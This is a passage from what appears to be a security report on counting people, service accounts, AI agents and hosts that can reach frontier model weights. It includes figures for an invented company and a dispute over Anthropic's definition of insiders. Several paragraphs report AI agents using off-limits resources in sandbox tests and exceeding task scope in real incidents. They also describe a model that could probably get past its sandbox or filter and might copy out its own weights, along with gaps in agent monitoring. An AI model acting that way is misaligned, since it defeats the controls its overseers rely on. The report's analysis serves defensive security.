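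There are also reasons to give outsiders access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that models used only internally get little outside scrutiny, and independent evaluators can check a developer's claims better if they can do more than send prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that more access can mean more leaks, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. It suggests technical, legal and physical safeguards, but notes that companies may have few staff who know how to apply them or have time to. Evaluators who can reach the weights should be counted along with the contractors. They would lose that access at RAND's fourth level, which bars third parties from the weights.

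The case for wider access is therefore strong for code that runs in a controlled environment and for a modest number of people in an isolated room. It is weak for letting researchers open the files on ordinary machines, which is mainly a convenience. Researchers who lose that convenience may disagree, especially if the replacement is slow or arrives late.

### What developers disclose

Shah and colleagues say many people tend to have access to the weights because collecting data, training a model and refining it afterwards takes many teams. Google DeepMind applies least privilege and gives each person access only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team continuously supervises who can reach which part of the model's infrastructure and how each person uses that access. It looks for access it can remove and for unusual behaviour, which might be an early sign that someone has tricked an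 employee.

The same paper recommends limiting how many people can reach the weights "unilaterally", meaning without anyone else's involvement. This excludes people who have access but need a colleague's approval to use it. The paper does not give the size of either group.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's account of its security measures gives the share of employees who work on security or related tasks (5.2%) but not the number who can request the weights.

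That missing figure matters because it is also the number of insiders against whom Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 offers no assurance. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether that number is 20 or 500. The level, which belongs to the company's own scale and not RAND's, covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to these systems or can request temporary access. The definition depends only on access, so a loyal engineer who can request the weights for an afternoon counts as sophisticated. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes a later risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope and that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved.

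The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting their weights from insiders and criminal syndicates, while others have made no public security commitment. A developer can make such a commitment without reporting how many people have access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026, says that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice, which suggests that developers did not yet normally report the number of people in each access tier.

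The paper proposes sending the counts to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing defences against insiders could help a malicious insider. This is a good reason to keep the details of monitoring secret, but a weaker reason to hide a total, which identifies nobody and would be of little use to a recruiter deciding whom to approach. Regulators could ask for the figure in any case. The EU's code already requires signatories to describe all their security measures to the AI Office, while the laws in California and New York leave developers considerable discretion over what to include in their reports on internal use.

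### A comparison from Twitter

One such headcount became public through Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022, who later filed whistleblower complaints with the American authorities. According to Fortune (2022), he alleged that around half of Twitter's 7,000 employees had access to sensitive user data, with little oversight. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, gave a different summary of his letter to Congress, reporting that most engineers could reach user data and the production environment (the live systems that run the site) at any time. It added that Twitter kept no logs of who accessed what, so the company could not have checked afterwards who had used their access.

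Both summaries report allegations, but one covers all employees' access to user data, while the other covers engineers' access to user data and the live systems. Half of 7,000 is about 3,500 people, but that figure does not establish how many could alter the site.

Zatko was worried about tampering as well as snooping. CNN (2022) reported that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, he feared that an employee who sympathised with the attackers might manipulate the platform, and he tried to restrict engineers' access to the production environment. According to KVIA, Twitter replied that employees could change the live product only after their code had met record-keeping and review requirements. If true, this reasonably answers the fear of tampering. It does not address how many people could read the data, and read access is all a thief needs to steal model weights.

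## Counting service accounts and AI agents

The invented company's count of 92 people excludes eight accounts that software uses. These need a separate count because a thief who takes over one of them can get the same files as a thief who takes over an engineer's account. AI agents are harder to count because they can work under an employee's account or have their own.

### Why software needs its own access

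A training run can last for months and saves checkpoints day and night, so nobody can approve each save by hand. Once the model is in use, more machines start automatically when customers send more requests, and each has to load the weights before it can respond.

An engineer could let these programs use her own account, but they would stop working when she left and the company closed it. The access log would also mix her actions with theirs. If each program has a separate account, an administrator can give it only the entitlements it needs and can cut it off without locking anyone out. A developer would typically have at least these seven:

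- **Training job:** reads the latest checkpoint when training restarts after a crash.
- **Checkpoint writer:** saves new checkpoints, and has no need to read or delete old ones.
- **Replication:** copies finished weights to storage in other regions.
- **Evaluation:** tests the model, often just by sending prompts, which requires no access to the weights.
- **Deployment:** puts an approved version where the machines that serve customers can find it.
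- **Inference loader:** reads that version into those machines' memory.
- **Backup:** reads the files it has to preserve and writes them elsewhere.

### What to record about each account

The security team should record each account's permissions, owner, last use, type of credential (the secret that proves the account's identity) and the number of people who can act as it. In the invented company's records, the eighth account is left over from a move between storage systems.

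| Account | Permissions on stored weights | Owner | Last use | Credential | People who can act as it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read checkpoints | Training lead | Today | One-hour token | 9 |
| Checkpoint writer | Write new checkpoints, read none | Training lead | Today | One-hour token | 9 |
| Replication | Copy the final file to other regions | Operations lead | Yesterday | One-hour token | 4 |
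| Evaluation | Read and copy all finished versions | Nobody | Today | Long-lived key | 30 |
| Deployment | Copy approved versions to production | Operations lead | Last week | One-hour token | 6 |
| Inference loader | Read the compressed version | Operations lead | Today | One-hour token | 6 |
| Backup | Read everything in main storage | IT manager | Last night | Long-lived key | 5 |
| Storage move | Read everything in main storage | An engineer who has left | 14 months ago | Long-lived key | 3 |

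Seven of the eight accounts have privileged access. The exception is the checkpoint writer, because someone who stole its credential could add files but could not read any. (The machine it runs on does have the weights in memory, which is a matter for the count of hosts.)

The permissions column should show what the account can do, which may be more than its program ever does. The backup program only makes backups, but anyone with its key can read everything in main storage.

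The owner is the person who decides whether the account should still exist. Under the account management control in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST, an organisation assigns managers to its accounts, reviews the accounts at an interval it chooses, and changes shared credentials when someone leaves the group that uses them. At the invented company, nobody would know whom to ask about the evaluation account, and the person to ask about the storage move has left.

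Outsiders can rarely check who is responsible for access rules. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks, risk reports and regulations to describe how a generic AI developer governs its internal AI use. They found a good deal about how developers enforce access rules, but nothing that identified who writes them. They acknowledge that developers may have such people but not disclose them. The worry is that code reviewers look at one change at a time, so nobody may notice that many small changes have together made the rules much looser.

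The date an account was last used helps the team find accounts that nobody needs, but an idle account can have a purpose. A company may keep one for restoring files after a disaster. It may also have decoys. In February 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and allied agencies recommended creating service accounts that no real program uses, so that any activity on them raises an alarm. A decoy with no real permissions on the weights does not belong in the count.

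In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, ranked ten risks of "non-human identities", a term that covers service accounts and the keys that software uses. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial translation, names all ten, and four of them fit these records closely. Two are "overprivileged", for an account with too many permissions, and "improper offboarding", for an account that outlives its purpose. The other two are "long-lived secrets" and "human use".

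### Keys and tokens

A long-lived key is a string of characters that works until someone cancels it. Programs have to store it somewhere, so copies tend to end up in configuration files, scripts and chat messages. A short-lived token does the same job but expires after minutes or hours, and the identity system issues a new one to the program automatically.

Service accounts rely heavily on good credentials because no person is there to confirm a login with a second device. The agencies that recommended decoys made this point in a warning about hackers working for Russian intelligence, who had broken into service accounts by guessing passwords. They added that these accounts often have extensive privileges.

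Short-lived tokens reduce the time a thief has, but an hour can be enough. At ten gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to download, so a developer needs other limits too. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, Anthropic says that privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour. It also caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments. To keep a stolen token from working on the thief's own machines, it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

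Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. This works for a person, who can wait for a colleague, but not for a machine that starts overnight to handle extra traffic. For software, the second employee has to approve the account's permissions, and any change to the program that uses them, in advance.

### Thirty people behind one account

The evaluation account is one line on the permission list, but 30 people can open the password vault that holds its key. Each of them can paste the key into a program on their own laptop and download the weights, so an attacker has 30 people to target. If the weights do leak, the log may show only that the evaluation account read them. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) similarly notes that when people use machine identities for manual work, it is hard to establish who was responsible if someone abuses the key.

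Counting the account as 30 accounts would also be wrong, since there is only one credential to protect and one set of permissions to cut back. The rule is to count the account once in the total for software, and to count everyone who can act as it in the total for people. A person can act as a service account if they can:

- see its key or password, or look it up
- request a token for it
- start or change the program that runs under it, without anyone else's approval.

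The team then counts each person once, at their highest level of access, as in the earlier headcount. People who would first need to obtain another permission belong in the analysis of effective access.

At the invented company, 12 of the 30 people with the evaluation key were already among the 28 who could copy the weights. Another 11 were in the headcount with weaker access, and seven had not appeared in it at all. Everyone who can act as one of the other accounts was already among the 28. The headcount therefore changes as follows:

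| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights | 28 | 46 |
| People with any of the counted kinds of access | 92 | 99 |

The number of people who can copy the weights has risen by 18, even though nobody has received a new permission. It is now more than twice the limit of 20 that RAND sets for its third security level.

Only 39 different people are behind the eight accounts. The last column of the account records adds up to 72 because it counts some people more than once. The seven privileged accounts and the 46 people should be reported separately, not as a total of 53, because the two counts measure different weaknesses. An attacker can blackmail a person but has to steal or guess a credential.

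The company can lower the number by replacing the key with tokens that the identity system issues only to the evaluation program's own machines, so that nobody has a key to look up. The team still has to count anyone who can change the evaluation program on their own. If those people are already among the 28, the totals return to 28 and 92. The company must also cancel the old key, since any of the 30 may have saved a copy.

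People can also obtain machine credentials in ways that no list records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors could use the models but took no weights. The counting rule would have missed them because it covers only people whom a company knows can get a key.

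### Why fewer accounts can mean more risk

A company can lower its number of service accounts by merging them. If the training job and the evaluation program shared an account, the invented company would have seven accounts, but a thief who broke into either program would gain the permissions of both. OWASP lists this practice as "NHI reuse". A drop in the number of accounts is an improvement only if the number of entitlements also drops.

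Companies that sell identity software often publish ratios of machine accounts to people, and some claim dozens of machine accounts for every employee. These companies profit from the problem they measure, and they do not all count the same things. If each of 1,000 machines running the inference loader had its own certificate, someone who counted certificates could report 1,007 machine identities at the invented company instead of eight. A company-wide ratio also does not measure who can reach the weights. A security team can reasonably treat a high ratio as a reason to look for accounts it has missed, but not as a benchmark.

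### Two ways to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out, for example by running commands and editing files. A company can give the agent the permissions it needs by letting it use the credentials of the employee who started it or by giving it an identity of its own.

An agent that uses an engineer's credentials can reach everything she can, including any weights she has access to, even if she asked it only to fix a chart. The permission list doesn't change, and the log records the agent's actions as hers unless the company marks them separately. An agent with its own identity is a principal, like a service account, and can have far narrower permissions than the engineer.

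Suppose that ten engineers can read the weights and each runs 20 agents. The count depends on how the company sets the agents up:

| Arrangement | Principals that can read the weights | Agents that can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use the engineers' credentials | 10 | 200 |
| Agents share one identity that can read the weights | 11 | 200 |
| Each agent has its own identity, and five of these can read the weights | 15 | 5 |

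The arrangement with the most principals is the safest of the three. A manager who tracked only principals would see their number rise from 10 to 15 and miss the fall from 200 to five in the number of agents that can read the weights. A developer should therefore track both numbers. Agents may run for only a few minutes, so it makes sense to record the highest number that had access at the same time during the month.

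The rule for shared accounts applies to agents too, because anyone who can give an agent instructions may be able to act through it. If 60 employees can send tasks to agents whose shared identity has access to the weights, all 60 belong in the headcount, even if only ten have access in their own names. Outsiders may also need to be counted. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems comparable to its employees'.

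A count of privileged access should include AI agents that can read the weights, even though a well-trained agent might refuse to copy them for someone who should not have them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own documentation for agents states that a model's behaviour is not a security control. The article also describes an Anthropic test of whether six models would use off-limits resources to finish routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict a program's files and network connections). Claude Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these figures do not show how often this happens in everyday use. Explicit rules reduced the attempts and are worth writing, but denying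 an agent permission to read the weights is safer than telling it to leave them alone.

In several real incidents during 2026, agents exceeded the scope of their tasks, and some gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's engineers put most of their effort into restricting what an agent can do, for instance with sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections, rather than supervising each action, according to *How we contain Claude across products*.

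### 30,000 agents at Anthropic

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary gives the figure as over 30,000.

This is a count of agents at work, and it does not show how many principals they use. If all the agents used employees' credentials, they would add nothing to any permission list, but if each had its own identity, they would add up to 30,000 new principals. The figure also includes both agents that can reach the weights and agents that can only edit a test file, so it cannot be used as a count of weight access.

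According to Mint, Anthropic uses an online monitor to examine every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitor can stop a bad action it recognises, but the agent keeps its permissions, so it should still be counted.

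The monitoring also has gaps. In the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of its planned stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not reach every internal and external deployment (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*). That is compatible with the September claim if the 100% applies only to the most-used platform. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of the company's August 2026 report.

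According to its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic "occasionally" grants the model "relatively sensitive internal access", which it says increases the risk of exposing sensitive data. For its most autonomous internal uses of AI, the company relies on either a sandbox or an automated filter that blocks dangerous commands, and it thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these. It also considers whether the model might copy its own weights out of the company and run independently. It rates weight security, its other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together as only a weak safeguard against this, and puts more trust in its judgement that the model is unlikely to try.

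That judgement concerns one model, and Anthropic has less confidence in it than in its judgements of earlier ones. An agent's permissions are easier to check. *AI Security Priorities* ranks rules for what agents may do, written specifically enough to audit, third among its ten priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, though industry and government experts supplied the rankings. Anthropic could make its figure of 30,000 agents much more informative by adding how many of them can read the weights and how many people can give them instructions.

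## Counting access to training and inference hosts

The invented company's inference loader is a single service account, but it may run on hundreds of machines at once. Each is a host, a machine that loads the weights to train or run the model. Access to the copy in a host's memory needs a separate count because the permission list on the weight files does not protect that copy.

### From an encrypted file to readable memory

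When an inference host starts, its loader requests the weight files from the storage system, which checks the permission list and sends them. The key system releases the decryption key, and the host decrypts the weights into its memory and copies them to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The weights stay there unencrypted until the host shuts down or loads something else, because methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model.

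The storage system checks permissions only when the loader asks for the files. From then on, the host's operating system decides who can see its memory, and it normally lets an administrator see all of it. An engineer who has never had permission to open the weight files can therefore read the weights if she controls a host that has loaded them. Several kinds of control are enough:

| Form of control | Who typically has it | Why it reaches the weights |
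|---|---|---|
| Administrator login | Operations engineers | An administrator can read any program's memory |
| Debugging shell (a command line inside a running program's environment) | Engineers who fix faults | Commands typically run with the program's own permissions |
| Cluster administration (control of the software that assigns programs to machines) | Platform team | An administrator can change the program that loads the weights |
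| Memory snapshots | Staff who manage virtual machines, and crash-reporting tools | A snapshot saves the contents of memory as a file |
| Virtualisation layer (software that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones) | Cloud provider | It controls the memory that the virtual machines use |
| Physical access | Data centre technicians and repair contractors | Someone with the machine in front of them can attach equipment to it |

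Memory snapshots also create stored copies, which belong in the inventory. A tool that saves a host's memory after a crash may write weights to a folder that many engineers can open. Some tools save only main memory, not GPU memory, so the security team has to check what each one records.

### What to count

The security team should keep three counts:

- hosts that hold decrypted weights
- people who can control those hosts
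- outside organisations that can control them.

The key system's log is a good source for counting hosts, because every host needs the key. If a host appears in the log but not in the company's list of machines, someone may be running an unregistered copy. The number of hosts changes through the day, so the team can record the highest count for each month.

Developers often split a large model across several hosts. A one-terabyte model does not fit on a server whose eight GPUs have 80 GB of memory each, so two servers would each hold half. The team should count access to either server, since RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

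To count people, suppose that the invented company has replaced its evaluation key, which brings its headcount back to 28 people who can copy the weights and 92 with any of the counted kinds of access. The team then lists everyone who can control a host:

| Form of control | People |
|---|---|
| Administrator login | 16 |
| Debugging shell | 22 |
| Cluster administration | 9 |
| Memory snapshots | 7 |

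The rows add up to 54, but the list has only 40 different people because some appear more than once. Of these, 15 were already among the 28 who can copy the weights, and 14 were already in the headcount with weaker access. The other 11 are new to the headcount because they have no permission on any weight file.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights | 28 | 53 |
| People with any of the counted kinds of access | 92 | 103 |

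The debugging shell is probably the easiest form of control to cut back. Most engineers open one to find out why a program failed, and they could often learn this from logs on a separate system. The company could require a colleague's approval for the remaining cases.

The headcount already includes anyone who can change the loader's code on their own, because they can act as its service account. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published plans to require code review and multi-person approval for production code, to end lasting, high-privilege access to weights. It also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights.

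### Why the fleet grows while the permission list stays the same

If demand quadruples, the company needs about four times as many inference hosts, but all of them can use the same loader account.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Training hosts | 128 | 128 |
| Research and test hosts | 12 | 12 |
| Inference hosts | 160 | 640 |
| All hosts | 300 | 780 |
| Accounts that inference hosts use to read the weights | 1 | 1 |

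A manager who looked only at the permission list would see no change during the year, even though the number of inference hosts holding the compressed weights in memory rose from 160 to 640.

A company that grows from 160 inference hosts in January to 640 in December does not become four times as likely to suffer theft, because the same operations engineers may run all 640 and a dishonest engineer needs access to only one. Other risks, however, rise with the number of machines. If 1% of inference hosts miss a security update, the company has one or two unpatched hosts in January and about six in December. A larger fleet also tends to need more data centres and suppliers, each with its own technicians.

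The total number of hosts is a poor warning sign on its own because it rises whenever business is good. It is more useful to track worrying hosts, such as those missing from the company's list of hosts, behind on updates, or controlled by an outside organisation.

### Cloud providers and their staff

Most developers rent at least some of their hosts. The cloud provider runs the virtualisation layer and owns the building, so some of its staff may be able to reach the weights. Its customers rarely know how many, and the number would change with every shift rota. A developer can still count the organisations and record what each controls, along with the evidence that limits what its staff can do:

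| Outside organisation | Control over hosts | Evidence of limits |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud provider | Virtualisation layer and physical access | Independent review of its virtualisation system |
| Second cloud provider | Virtualisation layer and physical access | Contract only |
| Repair contractor | Physical access to the company's test hosts | Company staff escort every visit |

The hypothetical company should look first at the second provider, because a contract lets the company sue after a theft but does not prevent one.

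Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Level 3 protections lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats considered. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access. The report does not give the number of partner employees who can reach a host or describe how Anthropic checks that partners meet this requirement.

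### RAND's requirements for hosts

RAND's third security level calls for dedicated machines and no third-party access to them. A developer can meet the first requirement in a rented data centre by reserving whole servers, so that no other customer's programs run beside the model. The second is harder because the data centre provider is itself a third party.

RAND's fourth level adds confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and blocks or encrypts access to it from outside. The weights reach this area in several steps:

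1. The chip measures the software that has started in the protected area.
2. It signs a report of the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The developer's key system checks the signature and compares the measurement with the software the developer approved.
4. If they match, the key system releases the decryption key to the protected area, and the weights are readable only there.

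An administrator of the host can still switch it off but should see only encrypted data.

Under RAND's conditions, the protected area must resist physical attacks, and the key for the weights must originate inside it. The area may run only software that the developer has specified, audited and signed in advance, and this software may only decrypt the weights, run the model and encrypt the output. Without that last condition, an engineer could load a program that copies the weights, and the hardware would protect that program from interference.

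If a host meets these conditions, the team can remove its ordinary administrators from the count, but it has to add anyone who can approve new software for the protected area or change the rules for releasing the key. This second group is usually smaller and easier to supervise. A company with both protected and unprotected hosts should report them separately, because an engineer who administers even one unprotected host can still copy the weights.

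### Confidential computing on GPUs in 2025 and 2026

CPUs have offered protected areas for many years, but frontier models run on GPUs. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with the H100, launched in 2022. Microsoft and Google later rented out machines that supported it, but the early ones had a single H100, whose memory is far too small for a frontier model. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt the direct links between GPUs, which matters when a model is split across several of them.

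Confidential computing remains vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a machine uses equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between its processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors and showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to fake the reports that Nvidia's confidential mode relies on. Intel and AMD don't claim that their products stop physical attacks, but RAND's conditions include them. Confidential computing on this hardware therefore protects better against a remote administrator than against a technician who can work on the machine unobserved.

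Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has argued that frontier developers need trusted execution environments to protect weights across many kinds of data centre, according to Converge Digest. His argument for adopting the technology is not evidence of how many of Anthropic's hosts already use it.

Anthropic (2026) has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers from its production hosts come from a specific set of weights. This could expose a host that runs an altered model. It would not reveal theft, because copying the weights leaves the model's answers unchanged.

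### Anthropic's definition of an insider

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 promises strong protection against most attackers but excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Control of hosts became the subject of a public dispute over this standard. The dispute was about how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines those insiders. The definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which, read literally, covers anyone who can get into a host, even if they are not allowed to open the weight files.

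The wording took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated the standard. Before then, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change a minor revision in its version history.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for each danger the standard addresses. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this more likely through a jailbreak (a prompting technique that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For AI that automates research, it worried mainly about systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stolen weights.

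In November 2025, a critic argued in a public post that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. The argument ran as follows:

- The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
- Anthropic's weights run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the hosts.
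- A competent team with that access could extract the weights, since most of the protections described in Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing were not yet standard in data centres.

The critic said that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors, so the exclusion could not cover the providers' staff. The policy also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, but the critic thought this list was too short to include the cloud companies. The critic did not call the arrangement reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worthwhile within a year at about 6%, but objected that Anthropic should follow its published commitment as written.

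Some readers found the scenario far-fetched. One pointed out that such a theft would probably be a felony and that a company like Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. The critic replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

### The replies from Anthropic's staff

An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applied its Level 3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for particular providers. According to the critic, the executive later said that the May 2025 change addressed the complaint.

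A second employee first said that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He considered people with authorised access a natural category regardless of who employed them, and cited the definition of an insider threat used by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups using models of this capability, and did not think theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk.

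The critic estimated that this reading would class 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while people who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The critic answered that authorisation did not matter, since theft is unauthorised by definition and the policy refers to access to systems.

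The employee then said that he had associated the term with authorised access to weights and was not sure why the policy was worded differently. He concluded that the policy's scope included partner employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access, and said he believed Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that he did not know all the details, that the judgement was not his to make, and that he would push for a clearer definition in the next version.

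His first and last replies lead to different conclusions about a technician at a cloud provider. If the technician is an insider, Anthropic has made no promise about him that it could have broken. If he is not, Anthropic has promised strong protection against him, and whether it has kept that promise depends on how well the hosts are secured against him.

The critic has the better case on the meaning of "insider". The definitions appear in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation for the change also refers to employees. The employee took "insider" to mean someone with authorised access to weights, but the footnote doesn't mention such access.

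The claim that Anthropic was breaking its policy is harder to settle. Another commenter pointed to Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's virtual machines, which Amazon says its own staff cannot log in to and read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of extracting secrets from it. Both can be right, because a system may keep out every administrator and still fail against someone who takes it apart. No published test shows how long Anthropic's hosts would withstand a physical attack, so the policy breach is unproven.

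Another participant raised a problem that exists even if executives are honest. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, it is difficult to see how the company can promise strong protection against organised crime, which the policy does cover.

### What the 2026 policy says

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer defines basic or sophisticated insiders. It uses the safety levels to describe existing protections and, for future protections, drops the fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic found too rigid. The company still commits to maintaining or improving its Level 3 protections.

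This removes the disputed wording without settling who counts as an insider, and the company's February 2026 risk report still used the "sophisticated" category.

Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, it says, a developer should show that even insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. These insiders include employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but the policy does not mention the staff of cloud providers. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, though developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Google could host Claude and compete with it without being treated as a threat. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following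 these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. But a technician who opens a server in a provider's data centre may appear only in the provider's logs.

### How the definition changes the number

Suppose that four employees of the invented company's cloud providers have authorised access to the weights, and another 600 can administer or physically handle its hosts. The number of insiders then depends on where the company draws the line:

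| Who counts as an insider | People |
|---|---|
| The company's staff and contractors with access to the weights | 92 |
| Also its staff who can only control hosts | 103 |
| Also provider staff with authorised access to the weights | 107 |
| Also provider staff who can administer or handle the hosts | 707 |

A company is cautious if it uses the last definition to decide whom to monitor, but if it uses the same definition to decide whom its security promises exclude, those promises don't cover 707 people. A company that publishes a figure should therefore state which purpose the figure serves.

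A developer's count also changes when it moves to its own data centres. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data centre physical security to its safety roadmap because it is building more of its own sites and using more bare-metal hosts, which run without a provider's virtualisation layer. These changes remove some of the provider's administrators from the count, but a developer must add the technicians and guards it hires for its own buildings.

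## Standing access and just-in-time grants

An engineer has standing access to model weights if she can read them at any hour until someone removes her permission. With just-in-time access, she has to request permission each time, and it expires after a few hours. Between grants she is an eligible holder, someone who has no access now but may request it. She adds one to a headcount under either arrangement, so a company that replaces standing access with temporary grants needs other measures to see what has changed.

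### How a grant works

Suppose an engineer at an invented company wants to find out why the compressed version of a model gives worse answers than the original. She is an eligible holder for both files. A well-designed grant takes her through six steps:

1. She logs in with a physical security key and requests permission to read the two files for four hours. The system checks that she is on the list of eligible holders.
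2. She gives a reason by entering the number of the fault report she is working on.
3. A colleague who knows the work reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. The system issues a credential that can read those two files and nothing else, and that stops working after four hours.
5. She opens the files on a controlled machine, which records her commands and the amount of data that leaves.
6. After four hours the system cancels the permission and closes her session. She can also give the permission up early.

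A report number is better than a typed explanation because software can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's engineering practice, gives the example of support staff who cite a case number when they look at a customer's payment details. Software can then confirm that the case belongs to that customer. For weights, software could confirm that the fault report is open, concerns this model and has the engineer's name on it.

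Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record typed commands, and that even a complete recording can be hard to interpret. They prefer small tools that each do one thing, because the log then records exactly what happened. A reviewer learns much more from "ran the accuracy test on the compressed version" than from "opened a session".

Cloud providers sell software that runs this procedure. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a product in which an administrator sets who may request access, which permissions they get, how long access can last and whether they must give a reason. A request lapses if nobody answers it within 24 hours. Engineers can also book access up to seven days ahead, for example for a night on call. Approval is optional, so a company can truthfully say it uses just-in-time access even if nobody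 reviews the requests. Google calls each set of rules an "entitlement", so a list of entitlements shows who may request access but not who has it now.

### Emergency access

Approval takes time, and the approval system sometimes fails, so companies often keep an emergency route that gives a few people access without approval. It is called "breakglass", after break-glass fire alarms.

If the machines that serve customers stop responding at three in the morning and no approver answers, the engineer on call uses the emergency route. The system alerts the security team at once, and the next day her colleagues review what she did and whether it was necessary.

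Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting emergency access to the team that keeps the service running, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly so that it works when needed. If Google's network access system fails, they allow emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. Google usually leaves reviews of this access to the engineer's own team, whose members can tell if a colleague repeatedly opens something unrelated to their work. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may leave only one or two odd traces in each team they pass through.

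A next-day review may deter an employee who wants to keep his job, but it does much less against a thief with a stolen account, because the company can't get the weights back. Google has a stricter rule for its most security-critical services, where even emergency access needs another person's approval, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (last updated June 2024). The one exception is a lockout, when staff cannot get in by the normal routes. Google keeps the keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs everything people do with them.

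A developer could adopt the same rule for weights with little disruption to its customers. Restarting a failed service rarely requires a person to read the weight files, because the loader's service account reads them. Emergency access can let an engineer restart machines without giving her a command line on them, since a command line would expose the weights in memory.

### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what a security team needs to know about temporary access:

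| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Standing holders | People whose access has no end date |
| Eligible holders | People who may request access |
| Person-hours | Hours of access in the month, added up over everyone who had it |
| Peak simultaneous holders | The largest number of people with access at the same moment |
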